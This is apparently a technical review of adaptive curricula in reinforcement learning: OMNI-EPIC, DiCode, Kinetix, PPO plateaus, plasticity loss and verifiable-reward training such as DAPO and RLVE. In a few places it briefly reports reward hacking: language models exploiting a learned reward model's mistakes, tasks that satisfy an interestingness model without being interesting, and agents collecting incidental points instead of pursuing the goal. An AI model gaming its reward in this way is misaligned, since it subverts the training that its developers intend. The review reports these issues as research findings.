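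The first test used a modified version of Crafter, a 2D survival game. It had 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, and 90 boring, repetitive ones, such as "collect 7 wood". Another 1,023 tasks always counted as failures, to represent tasks far beyond the agent's ability. The second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 types of instruction. The third test used AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, where the language model GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote the conditions for checking them.

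| Method | Crafter: tasks learned | Crafter: interesting tasks learned | BabyAI: tasks learned | Kitchen: tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress with a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

An agent had learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or more than 60% of the time in the kitchen. The figures are medians of ten runs.

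In Crafter, the filter increased the number of boring tasks learned from about 46 to 68, although the agent hardly practised them. An agent that can collect wood evidently needs little extra training to collect seven pieces. The filter also performed almost as well as one that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. But the researchers had created the boring tasks by simple repetition, which makes them easy to recognise. The filter still helped when they tried combinations of tasks and reworded versions of the same task. A harder case would be a task that looks dull but teaches a skill the agent will need later.

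The kitchen results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on tasks that its own method had sampled. The two baselines drew random tasks with up to ten stages, whereas GPT-4 could suggest simple ones such as picking up a knife. Part of the gap between 13 tasks and 2 is therefore due to easier tasks rather than a more capable agent.

### Tasks written as code

In the first two of these tests, the language model could only choose from a fixed list. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write each task from scratch, including the world, the rules and the reward. The loop is as follows:

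1. The program picks a task from an archive of earlier successes and failures, and finds the tasks most similar to it. A language model reads these and describes a new task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
2. A language model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code sets up the world and calculates the reward. A separate function checks whether the agent has succeeded. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five chances to fix it.
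3. A language model compares the task with similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
4. A new agent trains on the task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task. If it fails, the language model can simplify the world or change the reward and let it try again. The task then joins the archive as a success or a failure.

The separate success check matters because a good reward for training is often a poor test of success. To teach a robot to run forward, the reward might depend on its speed, while the check tests only whether it has passed a certain point. The checks can be wrong. In a study with 50 people, human judgements agreed with them only 72.7% of the time. If a check wrongly reports success, the archive will list an unlearned skill as a basis for harder tasks. If it wrongly reports failure, the language model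 may simplify a task that the agent has already mastered.

Faldor and colleagues trained agents in five short runs. In the run they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the language model rejected one as uninteresting. The failures influenced later tasks. For example, after an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

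A longer run of 200 iterations shows the variety of tasks better. Starting from three tasks, it generated ball games, deliveries, and tasks with moving platforms and buttons. Some tasks were close variations, such as fetching an object within three minutes in one world and within five minutes in another. The researchers trained no agents in this run and assumed that every task could be solved, so it shows how many different tasks the language model could generate but not how many of them agents could learn.

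The full system produced a significantly wider variety of tasks than either a version without an archive or one without a test for interest. The runs with training used a version of ANNECS that also required a language model to find each new task interesting, and this count kept rising until the runs ended. However, the count relies on the same kind of judgement that selected the tasks.

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task, and Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that any agent became more general. They also used only one simulator and a robot with six actions.

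### Rewriting a game to teach it

Dreaming in Code (DiCode) also generates code, but it trains a single agent with the fixed goal of making it better at the survival game Craftax. The language model can change the starting conditions, the objective and some of the rules. For example, it might give the agent better equipment or reduce the damage from attacks.

DiCode starts from a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variations it solves less than a quarter of the time. This directs the search towards gaps between what the agent can and can't do. The language model receives the agent's results and writes a new variation, and the program discards code that fails in a short trial. The agent does a fifth of its training on the real game and the rest on generated levels.

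On 1,024 new Craftax worlds, the DiCode agent had an average return of 48.55. The best baseline, which trained on the ordinary game without a curriculum, averaged 41.59. The other baselines, including prioritised level replay and Sampling for Learnability, chose among the game's random seeds, which change the layout but not the rules. Changing the game itself therefore improved on ordinary training, while choosing among seeds did not.

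The largest gains came late in the game. The DiCode agent made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and reached the second underground floor in 32%, compared with 9%. It defeated gnome warriors in about 15% of episodes, while none of the baseline agents defeated any.

Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average return |
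|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Random choice of the level to rewrite | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Language model sees neither the agent's results nor the earlier level | 41.12 |

Without feedback from the agent, training on the generated levels was no more useful than ordinary training. Choosing the earlier level at random changed the average only slightly, but it reduced success against gnome warriors from 14.7% to 0.6%.

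Agents trained with DiCode tended to ignore a level's special goal and collect the points that Craftax gives for simple things such as eating and gathering resources. The language model therefore couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, of at least twice the agent's recent average return on the real game.

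DiCode can rearrange the world and adjust its rules, but it still can't add physical laws or mechanics that the game's engine doesn't support.

### Worlds generated by a neural network

A learned world model is a neural network that generates an environment as the agent moves through it, without a hand-written engine. Google DeepMind announced one called Genie 3 in August 2025. It creates an interactive 3D world from a text description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

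In November 2025, DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model that plays 3D games by looking at the screen. It first learned largely from human demonstrations, then practised by itself in games it had not seen before. Gemini proposed tasks and scored the attempts, and later versions of the agent trained on the results. DeepMind reported that the agent improved on tasks it had previously failed, without more human demonstrations. It also reported that the agent could practise this way in worlds generated by Genie 3.

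This removes the need to program every object, but the worlds still depend on what the network learned from its training data. A world that stays consistent for only a few minutes is also unsuitable for tasks with a long chain of steps. A model scores the attempts, and its mistakes could mislead the agent, as mistaken success checks can in OMNI-EPIC.

### Does a language model's taste limit novelty?

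A language model learns what is interesting from human writing, so it may favour challenges that people have already thought of. It could also reject a task whose value becomes clear only later. In POET, for example, an agent improved its walk on flat ground by practising among stumps, which few people would have predicted.

Zhang and colleagues raise the related concern that a program optimising its tasks to satisfy a model of what is interesting will eventually find tasks that satisfy the model without being interesting. They suggest correcting the model with regular human feedback. This could fix particular mistakes, but it would also tie the system more closely to human taste.

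The first of three replies from Faldor and colleagues is that tasks similar to those in the training data would still be useful. This is reasonable if the aim is a broadly capable agent, but it does not show that the supply of new tasks is endless. Their second reply is that they searched online for their generated environments and found no identical ones. That is better evidence of new instances than of new kinds of task, since the same search would also miss a maze with a new layout.

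Faldor and colleagues' third reply is that a growing archive could lead the language model beyond anything in its training data, because each new task builds on earlier discoveries. The DiCode results give this some support, since the language model wrote much more useful levels when it was shown what the agent had done. But those levels were steps towards an existing game, and Faldor and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether generated tasks can go beyond human data.

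Enhanced POET's ranking measure could test whether a generated task is new without relying on a language model's judgment. If a varied group of agents ranks in a different order on the new task than on earlier ones, it probably requires something that the earlier tasks did not. OMNI-EPIC already trains a separate agent for each task, so it has a suitable group, but running every agent on every new task would require a lot of compute as the archive grew.

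## Why can agents stall even when tasks are well chosen?

An agent can stop improving even while its curriculum keeps supplying tasks of suitable difficulty, because of a problem in the learning algorithm or in the agent's network. The algorithm may change the policy too much after each batch of attempts, so that each update partly undoes the last. Long training can also leave a network less able to learn. In Kinetix, a space of generated physics tasks, agents that learned from far larger batches kept improving for up to a trillion steps, which is strong evidence that oversized changes had been limiting progress. Networks in these experiments also deteriorated measurably during long runs, but it is less certain that this causes the stall.

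### Kinetix: many bodies, one goal

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, built a generator of two-dimensional physics tasks out of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent always has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, using whatever motors and thrusters the scene contains. Success ends the episode with a reward of 1, and touching a red shape ends it with −1. At each timestep, the agent also earns a small reward of

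κ · (distance before − distance after)

where the distance is between the green and blue shapes and κ is a constant that keeps this reward from dominating. Although the goal never changes, the tasks include balancing a pole on a cart, walking, grasping and pinball, and the agent may have to control a different body in each one.

The tasks come in three sizes. Small tasks have up to five polygons, two circles and one joint, while large ones have up to twelve polygons, four circles and six joints. The generator rejects any task that is solved when the agent does nothing, but it can't filter out impossible tasks. Matthews and colleagues therefore chose training tasks with Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which favours tasks the agent solves about half the time and so leaves out impossible ones. In their preliminary tests, prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL did not significantly outperform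 domain randomisation.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 5 billion steps on each task size and tested them on 74 hand-designed tasks. The agent trained on small tasks solved most of the small test tasks without practice on them. The medium agent solved a lower share of its tests, and the large agent improved slowly and unevenly. An agent trained on large tasks with domain randomisation did worse than a random agent. In a longer run with SFL on large tasks, scores were still trending upward, and they expected further training to help.

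The agents were also useful starting points for learning particular tasks. In one task, a car must back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap, which reduces its reward at first. An agent trained on this task from scratch never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded in about 5% of attempts before any training on the task, and those successes gave it enough signal to become reliable after a little fine-tuning. Matthews and colleagues saw this pattern on only two of the 74 tasks. Fine-tuning usually beat training from scratch on the large test tasks, but it was slower on one obstacle course.

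### How PPO can overshoot

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that many plateaus come from the way PPO alternates between two steps. In what they call the outer loop, PPO collects a batch of experience from many simulated environments at once. In the inner loop, it fits the policy to that batch in many small gradient steps.

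A batch gives only an estimate of which changes to the policy would help. Early in training, large improvements are available, and even a rough estimate is enough to find them. Later, the remaining improvements are small, and chance differences between batches can hide them. If the inner loop still changes the policy a lot on each batch, much of that change fits noise, and the policy keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it.

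Beukman and colleagues compare this to a simple mathematical problem. The task is to minimise the sum of the squares of 50 numbers, and the solution is to make them all zero. The algorithm can measure the gradient only with random noise, which has a standard deviation of 3/√50 for each number. With a step size of η, each update is

x ← x − η(2x + noise)

The pull towards zero weakens as x gets closer to the solution, but the noise stays the same. Eventually the two balance, and the average squared distance from the solution stops falling at

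9η ÷ 4(1 − η)

With a step size of η = 0.1, the typical distance from the solution is 0.5, however long the algorithm runs. With η = 0.01, it is only 0.15, but progress is much slower. Without noise, getting ten times closer to the solution would take about 114 steps, compared with about 10 at η = 0.1. The algorithm could instead keep η = 0.1 and average ten gradient measurements before each step, which reduces the typical distance to 0.16. Both remedies should also work for PPO, which could change the policy less after each batch or collect more data for each batch.

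### Restarting a stalled agent

Beukman and colleagues tested this account on 512 generated robot bodies, each of which had to reach a goal. They used a variant of PPO that holds the policy close to an average of its own past versions. If the average reaches further back, it restrains the policy more strongly and the outer step is smaller.

When the past versions were only about eight gradient steps old on average, the robots' success rate levelled off early. Tuning the inner loop's learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, did not fix this. During the plateau, the gradients stayed large and the policy kept changing a lot without getting better.

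The researchers then took a saved copy of a stalled agent and continued its training with a stronger restraint. Learning resumed immediately, and the agent eventually did as well as one trained with the stronger restraint from the start. When they weakened the restraint on a good agent, its performance dropped to the lower plateau.

This is the most direct evidence for the oversized-step explanation, because the tasks and the network's existing weights stayed the same. A network that had permanently lost its ability to learn would not have recovered so easily. The tasks also cannot have run out of useful signal, since the agent learned more from them as soon as the setting changed.

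Beukman and colleagues combine the amount of data and the size of the policy change in one number, the data-to-divergence ratio:

ratio = timesteps in the batch ÷ KL divergence between the old and new policies

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and is zero if they haven't. If a batch has 500,000 timesteps and the divergence is 0.01, the ratio of timesteps to divergence is 50 million. Collecting twice as much data or halving the divergence would double this ratio.

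Agents with a low ratio plateaued early. Agents with a very high ratio learned too slowly to reach their potential before training ended. The best ratio was higher for longer runs, so a ratio that looks best in a short experiment may cause a plateau in a long one.

### Improvement up to a trillion steps

Running more environments in parallel raises the ratio in two ways. It adds data to each batch, which reduces the noise. It also reduces how much the policy changes for a given amount of experience, because PPO keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the batch, and the same experience fills fewer batches when each is larger.

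The extra data also requires either more gradient steps or more data for each step. On the robot tasks, keeping each gradient step the same and taking more of them worked most reliably. This also helped on a set of difficult robotics tasks, where an earlier study had used 98,304 timesteps for each gradient step. Reducing that to 16,384, with no other change, made ordinary PPO perform much better.

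The standard Kinetix setup runs 2,048 environments for 256 timesteps each, or about 520,000 timesteps per batch. Beukman and colleagues trained this setup with SFL for longer than Matthews and colleagues had, and tested the agent on a fixed set of random tasks from the same generator. The agent levelled off before 10 billion steps and then got worse, contrary to the earlier expectation that more training would help.

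With 1,048,576 environments, each batch had about 268 million timesteps, and performance kept improving up to a trillion steps, with much higher final scores. Large tasks benefited most, while about 65,000 environments seemed to be enough for small ones. Results on the hand-designed tasks were noisier but followed roughly the same trend.

A trillion steps make up only about 3,700 of these huge batches, while the standard setup goes through about 19,000 batches in its first 10 billion steps. The agent trained on the huge batches therefore changed its policy far less often, but each change used 512 times as much data.

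The million-environment agent also had a wider choice of tasks. SFL searched about 4 million candidates at a time for it and kept 8,192, compared with 12,288 searched and 1,024 kept in the standard setup. To test whether this explained the improvement, Beukman and colleagues gave an agent with 8,192 environments more candidates and a larger store of selected tasks. It still reached a plateau, so better filtering was not enough to keep it learning. Making updates smaller by cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value avoided the early plateau, and restraining the policy more strongly delayed it.

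The effect of the learning rate is a little surprising, since tuning it had not helped the weakly restrained robots. The effect may depend on how far the outer step is from a suitable size. It also makes the Kinetix results harder to interpret, because a lower learning rate could both reduce thrashing and protect the network from deterioration.

The million-environment result comes from three runs per setting and required 128 graphics processors. Matthews and colleagues reported that a billion steps on large tasks took about 14 hours on one processor, so a trillion steps would take about 1.6 years at that speed. A smaller computer could collect the same large batch piece by piece before updating the policy, but this would take much longer and require more storage.

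Beukman and colleagues also limit their explanation to tasks with frequent rewards. In Kinetix, the agent earns some reward whenever it brings the two shapes closer, so it can learn which actions helped even from a failed attempt. If the only reward is for complete success and the agent never succeeds, a larger batch may just contain more failures. Almost every Kinetix environment also runs a different task, so a larger batch is more varied, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of variety from that of reduced noise.

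### Deterioration inside the network

Obando-Ceron and colleagues looked for problems inside the learner during Kinetix runs of 2 billion steps. They concentrated on PLR, which replays tasks where the agent's returns exceed its value estimates. Three measurements got worse as training continued:

- **Size of the weights:** The network's weights grew on all three task sizes, with the most growth on large tasks. Each update therefore became smaller relative to the weights it was changing.
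- **Order of the value estimates:** The researchers ranked situations by the predicted return and by the actual return, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It fell most on large tasks, so the network became worse at telling promising situations from poor ones.
- **Variety of internal representations:** They counted how many independent directions were needed to capture 99% of the variation in the network's internal activity. This number, the effective rank, fell most sharply on large tasks. At the same time, the network's responses to different situations became more alike.

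PPO's advantages and PLR's choice of tasks both depend on the value estimates, so poor estimates can reinforce the wrong actions and distort the curriculum.

PLR's priorities differed most clearly from learnability on large tasks, which the agent rarely solved. Regret stagnation could cause this mismatch, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues did not show that the Kinetix tasks had regret that no agent could remove. They suggest that the learner may instead have become less able to benefit from the tasks it received.

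They then tried to fix the learner without changing the curriculum's rule. Their preferred method combined two existing techniques, weight clipping and categorical value prediction. After each update, weight clipping moves any weight in the value network that has left a fixed range back to the nearest limit. Categorical value prediction divides the range of possible returns into 51 bins, and the network predicts a probability for each bin. When a network predicts a single number instead, an error of 10 normally produces a gradient at its output ten times as large as an error of 1. With bins, the gradient at each output never exceeds 1 in size, so occasional large errors have less influence.

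On large tasks, weight clipping greatly increased the agent's return, while categorical prediction alone had a smaller effect. Using both gave about the same result as clipping alone. On small tasks, each technique helped, and using both gave the highest return. The combination kept weights from growing and preserved the order of the value estimates on all three task sizes. It also changed the curriculum, because PLR applied the same rule to different value estimates.

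The same combination improved results with SFL, ACCEL (which edits promising tasks) and domain randomisation. Domain randomisation never changes the mix of tasks, so stabilisation can help learners even without an adaptive curriculum, though adaptation may make the problem worse.

Longer training made the difference clearer. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended PLR training on small tasks from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agent's return fell and its weights kept growing. The stabilised agent maintained its success rate on the hand-designed tasks, and its return on generated tasks kept rising.

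These experiments show that changing the learner can improve training under the same curriculum, but not which internal change caused the original stall. Obando-Ceron and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute it to weight growth. Their results also count against a simple explanation based on effective rank, because on small and medium tasks the stabilised agents ended with a lower rank than the ordinary agents but earned higher returns. All the evidence comes from PPO in Kinetix.

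### Plasticity loss in other settings

Many researchers have studied such deterioration as plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. Plasticity loss differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at things it has already learned, so an agent could remember every old skill and still be unable to learn a new one.

Forgetting and plasticity loss are easy to confuse. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on small Kinetix tasks, then medium ones, then small ones again. Its performance on medium tasks rose during the second stage and fell during the third. They describe this as a sign of forgetting or plasticity loss, but the fall is more direct evidence of forgetting. To show plasticity loss, they would have needed to test how well the agent could learn something new. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that their stabilised agent kept more of its medium-task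 performance in the same experiment, and they note that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues provided some of the clearest evidence for plasticity loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to distinguish between two types of object. The tasks did not get harder on average. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse.

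They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot learned to walk well at first but got worse after successive changes. When the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Its network's weights had grown, most of the network's units had become inactive, and its representations had become less varied.

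The result with constant friction shows that PPO can fail even when the task doesn't change. As the robot's behaviour changes, the robot reaches different situations, so its network has to keep learning from new data. An adaptive curriculum of generated tasks adds to this change in the data by changing the tasks as well.

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested procedurally generated levels more directly. In one experiment, an agent collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes, training in each round on 100 new mazes from the same generator. An agent that kept its network from round to round did worse in later rounds than one that started each round with a new network. The problem therefore appeared even though the new tasks were of the same kind as the old ones. However, each round used only 100 mazes, far fewer than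 the generators behind XLand or Kinetix provide.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended successive tasks so that networks moved between them in small steps, and the networks lost much less plasticity than after abrupt changes. A smooth curriculum might therefore protect an agent somewhat, but these experiments used classification and text tasks, not reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues' walking robot shows that even a constant task does not always protect a PPO agent.

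### Disagreement about the cause

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, directly measured lost capacity in PPO agents playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. They copied an agent's network at different points in training, then trained each copy for the same amount of time to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Copies from later in training ended with larger errors, so the agent's network had become worse at learning an unrelated task.

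Taking more passes over each batch made representations deteriorate faster. In several games and robot tasks, performance eventually collapsed. In the worst cases, every unit in the network's last hidden layer became inactive, and the agent's action probabilities were the same in every situation.

Moalla and colleagues also found that deteriorating representations weaken PPO's limit on policy changes. A network that represents different situations in almost the same way can't easily change its behaviour in one without changing it in the others. Larger policy changes can then damage the representations further. This connects the deterioration with the oversized steps that Beukman and colleagues describe.

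*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) also links exploration to loss of plasticity. It studies agents whose actions vary around a preferred value with standard deviation σ, which shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of its actions. Under the paper's assumptions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpest curvature of the training objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, these lower bounds rise by factors of 10 and 100, so gradient steps that were safe early in training can become too large.

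This mechanism doesn't apply to the Kinetix agents of Matthews and colleagues, which switch motors and thrusters on or off and have no σ. But it illustrates how a fixed learning rate can become unsuitable during training.

Researchers have not agreed on a general cause of plasticity loss, or even on the role of gradients. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) identifies weakening gradients as one of two causes, whereas Grieco and colleagues show how gradients can grow without limit. Juliani and Ash found no significant linear relationship between gradient size and plasticity loss in their mazes, but they did find that agents with larger weights and more inactive units tended to do worse.

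Unstable value learning, rather than plasticity loss, may explain some failures. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and added noise to the agents' observations and actions. In the most difficult settings, unstable value learning became the main cause of failure. Value estimates were also important in Obando-Ceron and colleagues' experiments, although PPO and SAC learn values differently.

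### Keeping a network able to learn

Most remedies for plasticity loss either limit the size of the weights or bring back some of the randomness that a new network has. L2 regularisation pulls every weight slightly towards zero after each update. Shrink and Perturb does the same and also adds small random changes to the weights. Both helped Dohare and colleagues' image classifiers maintain or improve their performance over thousands of tasks.

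Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units during training. It estimates a unit's usefulness from its activity and the size of its outgoing weights. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not immediately change the network's output. The method also protects new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

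The walking robot improved throughout the 50-million-step constant-friction experiment when trained with continual backpropagation and slight L2 regularisation. L2 regularisation alone also stopped the weights from growing, but it made them so small that the robot couldn't commit to good behaviour.

A remedy that works in one setting can fail in another. In Juliani and Ash's mazes, resetting only the last layer did not solve the problem. Pulling the weights towards their initial values worked better, as did Shrink and Perturb. Layer normalisation fixed performance on the training mazes but did not consistently fix it on new ones.

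The most thorough option is to start again with a new network. This discards the agent's skills unless the new network first learns them from the old one, as happened between generations in XLand.

### Telling the explanations apart

A few tests on the same stalled agent could show whether oversized policy changes or a deteriorating network is the main problem:

| Test | Expected result if policy changes are too large | Expected result if the network has deteriorated |
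|---|---|---|
| Restrain the policy more strongly | Learning resumes quickly | Little recovery |
| Collect a much larger batch for each update | Learning resumes | Little recovery |
| Train the network to copy a random network | It learns as well as a new network | It learns worse than a new network |
| Teach the agent's skills to a new network and continue with the same settings | The new agent stalls at a similar level | The new agent improves further |

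If none of these changes helps, the curriculum or the task space may be limiting progress. Trying a new source of tasks would then be a better test than changing the learner again.

Experiments point to different causes in different settings. Beukman and colleagues' robots started improving again when changes during training were restrained more strongly, which suggests that the changes had been too large. Moalla and colleagues' copying test showed deterioration in Atari and robot agents. In XLand 2.0, students overtook teachers of the same design, which also suggests a problem in the teachers' networks. Neither Beukman and colleagues nor Obando-Ceron and colleagues report these tests on a Kinetix agent that had already stalled, so the cause of its plateau is less certain.

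Some of the Kinetix evidence favours oversized changes. Damage that simply accumulated with every gradient step should have been worse in the million-environment run.

The larger run took about 30 million gradient steps to reach a trillion timesteps, while the standard setup took only about 5 million in its first 10 billion, yet only the standard agent stalled. The comparison is imperfect because the larger run also used more data and a higher learning rate for each gradient step.

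Oversized updates don't seem to be the whole explanation. In the problem with 50 numbers, updates that are too large produce a flat plateau, but the standard Kinetix agent got worse after its plateau, so something else must have changed during training. The batches may have become noisier, updates of the same size may have had larger effects, or the network may have deteriorated.

Both explanations can be true at once. If the value network gets worse at ranking situations, the advantage estimates become less accurate, and policy changes that used to be a suitable size become too large for the quality of the data. Larger batches would then help by averaging out some of the noise, and weight clipping would help by keeping the value estimates accurate.

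In Kinetix, the advantage of using very many parallel environments appears mainly in longer runs, after the standard setup has levelled off. This may explain why Beukman and colleagues benefited from using far more than 4,096 environments, while Obando-Ceron and colleagues found little benefit on small tasks from increasing the number from 2,048 to 4,096. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained for only 2 billion steps in this comparison. Their stabilised agent also outperformed the ordinary one with as few as 128 environments, so stabilisation may be especially useful to researchers who can't run many environments in parallel.

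Neither study combined weight clipping with a million environments. If deterioration harms learning mainly by making updates noisier, clipping should help little with batches that large. If clipping still helped a lot, the network would probably have a problem that more data cannot fix.

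## Does adaptive difficulty keep language models learning?

Adaptive difficulty keeps supplying language models with problems they can learn from. In one experiment, a small model that had stopped improving began improving again after its training switched to adaptive difficulty. The gains so far are a few percentage points, on models far smaller than today's leading ones, and some models have barely improved even with plenty of suitable problems.

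### Verifiable rewards and fixed problem sets

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes an answer to a problem and a program checks it. The training system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't. The check replaces a learned reward model, whose mistakes a language model can learn to exploit, but it restricts training to problems with checkable answers, such as maths, programming and logic puzzles. To make checking easier, the DAPO team had a language model rewrite maths problems so that every answer was a whole number.

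Most RLVR projects train on a fixed set of problems, which teach the model less as it learns to solve them. In the DAPO team's runs, the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt kept rising, and such problems provide no learning signal. A model can also become good at its training problems without becoming equally good at new ones. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained small models on GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 grade-school maths problems. Accuracy approached 95% on the training problems but stayed below 60% on the test problems.

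Replacing a used-up problem set is expensive. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,000 maths problems, took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) therefore favours programs that generate problems, because they never run out of new ones and can adjust the difficulty.

### What dynamic sampling saves

DAPO uses dynamic sampling to discard uninformative problems. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the program discards the problem if all the attempts are right or all are wrong. It then draws more problems until it has a full batch of 512 with mixed results. Without this step, each batch contains fewer useful problems as training continues, and the updates become noisier.

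The DAPO team added their changes to GRPO one after another and tested a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest single improvement. Its effect might have been different if they had added it earlier.

Dynamic sampling keeps unhelpful problems out of the update but still spends computation on them, because the program has to generate and check all 16 attempts before it can tell whether a problem is useful. If a share f of problems gives mixed results, filling the batch takes about 512/f problems. With f = 0.5, the model makes about 16,000 attempts and the program discards half of them. With f = 0.1, it makes about 82,000 and the program discards 90%. *DAPO* argues that the extra attempts may add little time because the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes. In its experiment,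 the model reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling.

The filter can also remove the problems that a model most needs training on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives hard problems more attempts instead of discarding them after a fixed number. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more compute and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

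### How RLVE adjusts difficulty

RLVE, a method from Zeng and colleagues, adjusts the difficulty of problems before the model attempts them. The researchers wrote its 400 verifiable environments by hand. Many come from programming competitions, but the model must work out the answer without running code.

An environment can check answers to some problems that it could not easily solve, so these problems can be harder than the ones the designers' own programs can solve. To make a Sudoku puzzle, the generator starts with a completed grid and hides some of the numbers. To make an integration problem, it differentiates a function and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The checker then tests the model's answer by differentiating it.

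Each environment has a lowest level ℓ and a highest level h, both of which start at 0. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random between ℓ and h. It also counts the attempts b at level h and the number a that are correct. After at least 128 attempts, it applies the rule

if a/b ≥ 0.9, raise h by 1

and restarts the count whether or not h has changed. The range can cover at most four levels, so once h passes 3, ℓ rises with it.

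In the sorting environment, the number of items to sort is roughly 3 × 1.1^d at level d, so training begins with arrays of three numbers. If the model sorts 110 of the first 128 arrays correctly (86%), it stays at level 0. If it later sorts 116 of 128 correctly (91%), level 1 opens and supplies about half of the new sorting problems. Level 0 drops out when level 4 opens. Once the highest open level, h, reaches 20, the arrays contain about 15 to 20 numbers.

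The sorting environment also gives partial credit. If x of the N numbers in the answer are in the right position, the reward is (x/N)^10. With ten numbers, the reward is 0.35 for nine in the right position and 0.001 for five. Two failed attempts can therefore receive different rewards, so the model can learn from them before it sorts an array perfectly.

The simple rule of Justesen and colleagues lowers the difficulty after a loss, but RLVE never lowers h. If a model forgot how to sort long arrays, RLVE would keep giving it long arrays, along with slightly shorter ones from the other three levels.

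### Fixed ranges compared with a moving one

Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed difficulty ranges: levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. In separate runs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They then tested it on 4,000 new problems of the same kind from levels 0 to 19 and on the 2,500 problems from their 50 held-out environments.

With levels 0–1, the model mastered even the hardest problems, so the signal fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0–100, some signal remained, but most attempts were wasted and the model did worse on both tests than with the moving range. By the formula above, a sorting problem at level 84 has about 9,000 numbers, but the model's answers could be at most 8,192 tokens long, so sorting problems at the top 17 levels were impossible.

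The 0–20 range had an unfair advantage on the test of familiar problems because it matched the test's range. The moving range still did about as well or better.

A designer could find a good fixed range for one environment by trial and error, but doing this for hundreds of environments is impractical. When the researchers trained four models on 256 environments at once, the highest levels after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0–20 for every environment included all of these levels, yet all four models did worse with it.

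Each environment defines its own difficulty levels. Going up a level might add a vertex to a graph in one environment and make an array 10% longer in another, so level 5 can be easy in one and very hard in the other. The moving range removes the need to compare levels across environments, but it can't correct a badly designed scale. If a model can't reach 90% at level 0, there is no easier level to move it to.

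### More problems or more kinds of problem?

Zeng and colleagues also trained the four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with everything else the same. The single environment was multiplication, and the set of four also included division, sorting and a number game. All four models became more accurate on the 50 held-out environments with each larger training set. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem.

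The 50 held-out environments are only a moderately strict test because some closely resemble training environments. For example, the models trained on a number puzzle called CountdownEqual and were tested on CountdownClose. They also trained on counting a graph's minimum spanning trees (the sets of edges that connect all its points with the lowest total weight) and were tested on finding one.

### Restarting a saturated model

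Benchmarks from other researchers are a stricter test. Zeng and colleagues used six, covering maths, programming and logic. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving.

| Further training | GPU hours | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| RLVE with 400 environments | about 1,100 | +3.37 points |
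| The original problem set | 3,600 | +0.49 points |

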